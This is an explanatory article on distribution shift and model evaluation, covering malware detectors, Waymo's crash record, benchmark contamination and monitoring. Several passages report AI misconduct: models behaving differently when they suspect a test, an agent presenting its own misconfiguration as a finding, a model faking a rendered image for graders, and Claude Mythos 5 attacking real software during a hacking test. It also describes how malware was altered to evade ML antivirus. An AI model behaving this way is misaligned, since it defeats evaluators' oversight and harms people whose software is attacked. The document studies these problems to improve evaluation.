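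Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set out three conditions for a fair test in *TESSERACT*:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each set must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

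The share of malicious apps in the test set affects F1, the measure that researchers in this field generally use. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). If half of the test apps are malicious, a detector that flags 90% of malicious apps and 2% of harmless ones has a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. If a tenth are malicious, the same detector has a precision of 83% and an F1 of 0.87.

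To summarize decay in one number, they calculate F1 separately for each month after training and take the area under the resulting line. With monthly scores f₁ to f_N,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f_k + f_(k+1))/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

AUT stands for "area under time". A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

They applied this to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the next two. The Drebin detector uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses in its code, while MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app calls functions of the operating system. With random splits, F1 was about 0.9 for Drebin and above 0.8 for MaMaDroid. In the time-ordered test, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. A buyer who saw only the random-split results could have expected far more from MaMaDroid than it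 delivered, especially since its designers had intended it to stay accurate longer than detectors like Drebin.

This was a common mistake. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They found at least some sampling bias in 90% of the papers, meaning that the data did not represent the cases a detector would be used on. They also found at least some data snooping in 73%, meaning the use of information that would not be available in practice, such as malware that had not yet appeared.

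One of their experiments shows how sampling bias can arise. Researchers often collect harmless apps from Google's official store and malicious ones from elsewhere, including Chinese app markets. A detector can then do well by recognizing the store, just as a pneumonia model can do well by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. In their test, the address of Google's store was among the most useful features for classifying an app as harmless.

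Researchers can now test on much longer records. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 1,380 malware families, and again finds that standard detectors get worse as the test apps get newer. About 37% of the apps are malicious, nearly four times the share that Pendlebury and colleagues consider realistic. The detector in the example above would have an F1 of 0.93 if 37% of the apps were malicious, so scores on *LAMDA* can be too optimistic even when all the training apps are older than the test apps.

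### Attackers who respond to the detector

Some of this decay would occur even if nobody were trying to evade detection, because programmers adopt new tools and harmless apps change too. But malware authors can often run a detector themselves and alter their programs until they pass, which shifts the distribution toward programs the model misclassifies.

In 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how easily malware could evade CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product based on machine learning. They found that the product was strongly biased toward rating a certain online game harmless, apparently because the antivirus makers had corrected an earlier tendency to flag it. The researchers copied text from the game's program file and added it to the end of known malware files. The malware worked as before, but the product now rated most of the files harmless.

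Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) automated a more sophisticated attack in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Their program transplants pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, in places where they never run. It took only a few minutes per app on average to produce a working version that evaded Drebin, or even a variant of Drebin that other researchers had hardened against such attacks.

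A time-ordered test covers changes that attackers had already made, including their responses to older detectors, but not their response to the detector under test, which did not exist when they wrote the malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Miller and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. Along with more than three million ordinary files, it has a separate set of malicious files that a group of antivirus products failed to flag at first. Detectors do considerably worse on these files, which gives a buyer some idea of how a detector copes with malware that has evaded other products.

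### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has measured the performance of its driverless taxis directly on the deployed population. Injury crashes are easier to count than missed diagnoses because someone usually reports them. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), the cars had driven more than 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

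These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the 82% reduction only two or three percentage points up or down, so the reliability of the comparison depends mainly on how accurate the estimate for human drivers is.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and weights each area by how much its cars drive there, which is importance weighting for covariate shift. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weights do not account for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages.

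Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. In its figures up to March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.91 for human drivers. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and the reduction would be 73%. Waymo does not adjust the rate for serious-injury crashes, where it finds a reduction of 94%.

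The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. It studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. But the rate for all crashes varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also had to judge which minor incidents a person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of 736 reports.

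### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six such events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, updated the software and began to resume them on June 25.

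On November 5, three Waymo robotaxis entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state barred the robotaxis from its freeways on November 11 and that Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that, according to the state, Waymo had already taken corrective action after incidents in May.

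Waymo has not said that construction zones were missing from the training data. In its July filing with NHTSA, the company left the space for a description of the cause blank, but elsewhere it attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognize a construction zone could well result from distribution shift. Giving it too little priority is a fault in how the software weighs dangers, which more training images of construction zones would not necessarily fix.

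Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two more recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One is for cars entering closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company said only that this may happen in unusual circumstances, and it was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already fixed that problem.

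None of the closed-lane incidents in November caused a collision or an injury, so they don't count as crashes, and the 82% figure is compatible with the problems in construction zones. The crash record shows that the cars did much better than the average human driver on city streets, in the places and weather where Waymo chose to operate. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo notes that the cities it serves get no significant snow. The record also combines nearly six years of changing software, so it cannot show how safe the latest version is.

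Waymo must report its crashes to the regulator, and it publishes each report's identifying number so that others can check its counts. Reporting mileage is voluntary, and ConsumerAffairs notes that other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures. The IIHS could therefore calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo. Companies with poor records have less reason to volunteer their mileage, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

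## Language models and agents: from benchmark to real work

A chest-scan model has one task, but a single large language model can answer medical questions, draft contracts and fix software. When people use it as an agent, it also takes actions, such as running programs or sending email, and may work on a task for days. Its developer cannot list the cases it will face the way a hospital can list the kinds of scan it expects.

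Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and disclose only part of what it contains, so outsiders usually can't check whether the training set included a given test question. The population is whatever users ask, and it changes as new people sign up and existing users find new uses. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a database of ChatGPT usage built from metadata on 8.3 million messages, which can show how people use the chatbot but not how often its answers are right.

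The test set is usually a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks that someone chose. Hong, Burnham and Bye note in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The margin of error for generalized accuracy, as NIST AI 800-3 defines it, covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

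A model can do worse for its users than on a benchmark because the benchmark questions were in its training data, because those questions are unlike real work, or because real users write differently from the test's scripts.

### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains its questions or close copies of them. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. Its score is 76%, but its accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 70%. This gap would exist even if users asked the same kinds of questions as the benchmark.

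Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark or closely matches its meaning. To find out how much contamination remained, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a test set in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, as Recht and colleagues had done for images. The original was GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For the new set, GSM1k, human writers produced 1,205 problems in the same style without help from any language model.

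The researchers checked that the new problems were not harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8k also scored about the same on both sets.

Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. But almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, whatever its size. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's questions tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests they had partly memorized GSM8k.

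The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Either they reasoned well enough not to need memorized answers, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues favor the first explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

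Contamination also affected SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding. Its tasks are real bug reports from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The original programmers' fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

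Those two faults distort the score in opposite directions. If the automated tests for 10% of the problems accept only the original programmer's fix, including details that the bug report doesn't mention, even a very good model that has never seen the fixes can't score much above 90%. A model that has memorized them can score higher, so near the top of the scale a higher score may be a sign of contamination rather than skill.

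Faulty benchmarks are common enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now audits them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one batch, one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four had too little information available to decide.

### Tasks unlike real work

A benchmark can also mislead when none of its questions have leaked. For example, it may compare two models on two kinds of work, but in a different mix from the mix that users bring.

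| | Coding | Letters | Benchmark (80% coding) | Users (30% coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 86% | 76% |
| Model B | 80% | 85% | 81% | 83.5% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but Model B is better for these users. Reweighting the scores to match the users' mix of tasks would correct this, as with the chest scans. However, benchmarks leave out a lot of office work because no program can grade it.

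Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric listing the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The score is the share of requirements the model met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, so this score does not mean two thirds of the work was done. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The work on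 every task would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the companies' newer models and four others. Again, none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's own index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap.

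The exact size of that gap is uncertain because there are only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The tasks also all come from one organization, which does research and publishes charts.

Other lists of professional tasks put the two models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. The comparison is not quite even, because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also rank Astra first, on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip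 design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and they criticize other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both ways of choosing fields are valid, but they sample different populations of tasks.

How a task is specified may explain part of the disagreement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most user feedback has been negative. OpenAI found that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on a legal benchmark where every assignment comes with a detailed brief. Colleagues and customers often leave out such details, so a model's skill at guessing them matters more at work than on the benchmark.

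Automatic grading can widen the gap further. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, and human graders judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The researchers also tried AI judges. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that these ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model had flaws that a judge could notice only by opening the file. The models in Hong's study also preferred their own output to better work by people.

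### Real users and scripted input

Benchmarks usually give the model a complete, well-written question, but users often leave out important facts and may not follow the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios to act out. Each person had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

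The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People given a language model were no better than the control group at choosing the right care, and worse at naming medical conditions. A company that looked only at the first row could have concluded that its model would make patients much better informed.

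The models and the medical facts were the same in both rows, so the loss must come from the conversation between model and user. The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Participants also had trouble using the models' suggestions. This is only partly a distribution shift in the usual sense. The messages the models received differed from the full scenarios, which is a change in P(x). But a user who ignores a correct answer reduces the model's benefit without changing its accuracy, so the researchers had to test the person and the model together.

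Bean and colleagues found that neither conversations with simulated users nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted how well real people would do.

The three models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger. But the old models already named 94.9% of the conditions correctly, so better medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap in naming them. A newer model might close it by asking better follow-up questions, and researchers would have to repeat the study with people to find out. The participants were also acting, and patients may describe their own symptoms more fully than an invented character's.

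Doctors can have similar trouble. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

### Models that recognize a test

A chest-scan model applies the same rule to every scan, so its accuracy changes only if the scans or the correct answers change. A language model's input can contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to cheat, and the model can behave differently because of them. The distance measure of Ben-David and colleagues uses a classifier to distinguish source inputs from deployment inputs, and a language model that recognizes tests has in effect learned such a classifier.

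Suppose that in 5% of real tasks an agent misuses passwords it comes across, but it never does so when its input looks like a test. If it recognizes 90% of test scenarios, a safety test will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. Running more scenarios of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around 0.5%. Training may have caused this without the agent planning to deceive anyone, by rewarding careful behavior only in situations that resemble tests. This failure is similar to goal misgeneralization.

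A test result can still be accurate when a model recognizes the test, as long as the model behaves the same way it otherwise would. For example, an agent that misused passwords 5% of the time whether or not it suspected a test would get an accurate score. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how much its behavior changes when it does.

There is now plenty of evidence that models suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though this figure includes runs in which it may have decided that the situation was real. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*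 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Developers report similar behavior in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal state to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post's main criticism is that the system card barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

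This makes good results hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 matched or outperformed the company's recent models on most measures of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developer intends. Better training and more frequent recognition of tests could each produce that result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated was the reason.

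Evaluators can measure the effect by running the same scenario with and without a cue. In a similar test, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning text when told that a monitor was watching them. Telling a model about oversight can therefore change its output, although less text is not necessarily worse behavior.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, argues that if models often detect audits and can hide bad intentions, audits should not be expected to catch them. It proposes measuring those abilities directly, including how well a model notices tests and how well it can do harmful work without detection. Evaluators could then decide how much weight to give a clean audit, which is much stronger evidence when the model cannot tell tests from real use or cannot act on the difference.

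A model can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

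### Tests built from real usage

Developers can remove many of the signs that a model is being tested, such as invented scenarios, by building the test from real conversations. A developer takes a random sample of recorded conversations, deletes anything that identifies the user, cuts each conversation off just before one of the old model's replies, and has the new model write that reply instead. Graders then count the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will give them after release. Once the model is released, the developer can check the forecast by grading a random sample of its actual conversations.

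Detecting rare behavior requires a very large sample. To be fairly sure of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000. The forecast also covers only what users asked the old model. They wrote their later messages in response to that model's replies, and a more capable model will attract new kinds of requests.

Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on files, websites and accounts. A developer can't let an untested agent send email from a customer's account, so someone has to build an imitation, which may contain new signs that it is a test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often there than in Petri, Anthropic's testing program, on which AISI built its tool.

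A test that makes the model less suspicious should forecast its behavior better, but only a comparison with real use can confirm this. The rebuilt Mythos 5 incident allowed such a comparison after the event. Researchers knew what the model had done to real people, and in the simulated copy it often reasoned and attacked in the same way. This is good evidence that a close copy of a real situation can reproduce real behavior, but weaker evidence that anyone would have found the problem beforehand, because AISI knew which situation to copy only after something had gone wrong in it.

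### How much carries over

Many benchmark gains carry over to new tasks. The leading models of 2024 had no trouble with arithmetic word problems that no model had seen, and models have since become far more capable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced an operating system that runs on a laptop. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model, on its first try, wrote six working games for a small keyboard that has no public instructions. The author judges that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and that its gaps are no longer about simple errors.

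Broadly trained models can handle many shifts that would have made an older model fail. A network trained on one laboratory's data for one robot usually does badly on a new task. Fable 5.2 was not explicitly trained for the tasks in RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, but it scored 64.9% and beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%. As with CLIP and sketches, broad training may help partly because fewer inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

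Scores on real work are rising too. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Progress was uneven, though, and Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25%, less than much older systems.

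Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, from its study because Fable 5.1 usually gets an acceptable result in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate it. Removing tasks that models already do well makes the remaining list harder, so the average score on it understates progress.

Benchmark gains carried over to Epoch's tasks in Anthropic's latest release but not in OpenAI's. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, and its average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but its average on Epoch's tasks stayed at 65%.

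## Monitoring a model in use and checking it against fresh labels

After release, a model's inputs and predictions accumulate without effort, but correct labels usually take work to collect. A hospital that runs its chest-scan model on 500 patients a week has 500 new scans and predictions at the end of the week, but perhaps only a handful of confirmed diagnoses. Most monitoring therefore uses inputs and predictions alone, and engineers turn to labels only when something looks wrong.

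### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Suppose an engineer records the average brightness of every scan. For each brightness value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of old scans below that value with the share of new scans below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If nothing has changed and there are n old and m new scans, this gap exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time. With 10,000 old scans and 100 new ones, a gap of 14 points or more is a sign of shift. With 1,000 new scans, 4.5 points is enough.

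An image contains thousands of numbers, so the engineer has to choose what to test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared the options in *Failing Loudly* (2019). They altered images of digits and everyday objects by adding noise, rotating them, making small changes designed to fool a network, or removing images of one class. The best detector ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities that the existing classifier outputs, and raised an alarm if any of the ten results would occur less than 0.5% of the time by chance. This threshold is 5% divided by ten, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or below.

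The table gives the share of shifts that three of the detectors found.

| New images | Test on the classifier's probabilities | Test on raw pixels | New classifier trained to tell old images from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

These averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With 1,000 images, the best detector found heavy noise 87% of the time but detected the removal of images from one class only 40% of the time. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the removal only 70% of the time. A hospital would therefore probably notice a broken scanner long before it noticed that one disease had become somewhat rarer.

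### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A detected shift may not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The detectors correctly found a shift, but the classifier was about as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers generally treat that split as random. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set, but this didn't hurt accuracy either.

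Collecting more data makes harmless alarms more common, because the test then picks up smaller differences. With a million old cases and a million new ones, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm.

Faults in a company's own software cause many alarms, and the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) followed a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and introduced several data faults over twelve weeks. In week 6, the software failed to look up the profiles of a substantial share of users. Repairing this would have improved the predictions very little, while a change to the list of payment types harmed them more.

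A serious shift can also go undetected. In the earlier example of concept shift with faint shadows, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 79.5% although neither the scans nor the model's outputs changed. A test on either would raise an alarm only 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate, however many scans the hospital collected.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labeling only the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labeling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 of the images. Because the method deliberately selects the most unusual inputs, the result is better as a warning than as an estimate of the model's overall accuracy.

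### Alarms based on disagreement

A monitor can ignore many harmless shifts if it tracks the model's decisions instead of its inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose such a monitor in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different classifiers that all fit the training data. For a batch of inputs, the monitor measures how often each classifier disagrees with the model and keeps the highest rate. It does this many times on old data to establish a normal range, then raises an alarm when the rate for a new batch is higher than 90% of the rates from the old data.

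The classifiers should still agree if the new inputs are unusual in a way that doesn't matter to the task, but they should start to differ if the training data didn't determine the answers for them.

The table compares this monitor with a test on the classifier's outputs, similar to the best detector in *Failing Loudly*. In both tasks the model had become less accurate, so a perfect monitor would score 100%.

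| Unlabeled cases | Tumor images from a new hospital: disagreement | Same images: outputs | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 images: disagreement | Same images: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 16% | 40% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 38% | 45% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 74% | 12% |

The false-alarm rate was set at 10% for both methods, so the output test was close to useless on the rebuilt CIFAR-10. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did about as well as the new one or better in most of these comparisons. However, it needs the original training data and further training where the model is used, which a hospital may not be able to provide.

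Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths among hospital patients using records from before 2018. The records changed afterwards, but the model stayed about as accurate and the monitor raised few alarms. It did raise alarms when they used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 on older patients. Results varied widely on small samples. With 50 patients from a heart disease dataset, the average detection rate was 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. One of the monitor's settings can also make it raise an alarm every time, which counts as perfect detection, so an engineer has to tune it carefully. Because the monitor uses only inputs, it can't detect pure concept shift.

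### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, which estimates how accurate the hospital's model now is, something an alarm doesn't do. The method uses the model's confidence, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

Suppose the hospital has ten old scans with known diagnoses, and the model is right on eight of them. Its confidences, in order, are

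0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58

The engineer picks a threshold that leaves eight of the ten above it, such as 0.70. The eight scans above the threshold need not be the eight that the model got right, because only the number has to match. The engineer then runs the model on ten new scans without diagnoses and gets

0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.73, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59, 0.55

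Six of these are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. The simpler method of averaging the confidences gives an estimate of 76.5% for the new scans.

The table gives the average error of both methods in percentage points, after the researchers had recalibrated the models' confidence on old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes in other image collections | 6.0 | 0.8 |
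| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 13 broad classes, with types of object absent from training | 21.6 | 6.6 |
| 26 broad classes of nonliving things, with types absent from training | 29.9 | 18.3 |

An error of two or three points is small enough for many decisions, and the method needs no fresh labels. It is least accurate on types of object the model has never seen, which is when a hospital would most want a reliable estimate. It also relies on assumptions about the shift, as any label-free method must. In the example of faint shadows, the model's confidence on each scan would not change, so the estimate would stay at 89.5% even though the true accuracy had fallen by ten points.

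Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A network trained on thousands of harmless moles and a few dozen melanomas tends to be overconfident when it predicts "mole" and underconfident when it predicts "melanoma", so they set a separate threshold for each prediction instead of a single one for both. Over 197 shifts in three image tasks, this reduced the average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and to 2.9 points when they first rescaled the model's confidence for each class.

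Accuracy is easier to estimate than measures that depend on rare classes. For F1, which combines precision and recall, Li and colleagues reduced the average error of four such methods from 21 points to 14. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, their average error in estimating accuracy was still 22 points. These estimates could badly mislead a clinic that mostly receives the kinds of patients who were rare in the training data.

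### Replaying today's faults on old data

If engineers know what has gone wrong with the data, they can reproduce the problem on old cases whose answers they have. Leest and colleagues start from an ambiguity that all the methods above leave unresolved. The music service's records can look the same whether users are losing interest and listening less, or a software fault has recorded zero for people who listen as much as ever. More users will leave in the first case, but the number leaving will stay the same in the second.

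Engineers first damage the old, labeled records in the same way as the current ones, for instance by deleting ages at the rate they are now missing. They then weight the old records to match the current mix of users, using only columns the fault hasn't affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and score its predictions against the old labels.

On the subscriber data with missing values, this method estimated the model's accuracy with an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming that nothing had changed. However, assuming no change gave a slightly lower error than this method when estimating the F1 of a loan-default model with missing values.

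The estimate failed more seriously in week 8 of the twelve-week trial, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model got much worse. It missed the decline because neither the data faults nor the visible mix of users accounted for it. The true labels arrived 37 days late, so a company relying on the estimate would have learned about the decline more than a month after it happened.

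### Certificates that expire

Some systems come with a statistical guarantee of accuracy instead of an estimate. A common kind applies to models that answer only when they are confident enough, and guarantees that at least, say, 90% of those answers are right. Engineers establish the guarantee by testing the model on labeled cases, and it holds as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the labeled ones.

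Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested such certificates on a changed distribution. Their models sorted requests by what the user wanted and declined to answer when their confidence was low. When the researchers raised the share of requests that fitted none of the categories to 30%, the precision of the answers fell to 75.3%, below the target of 90%.

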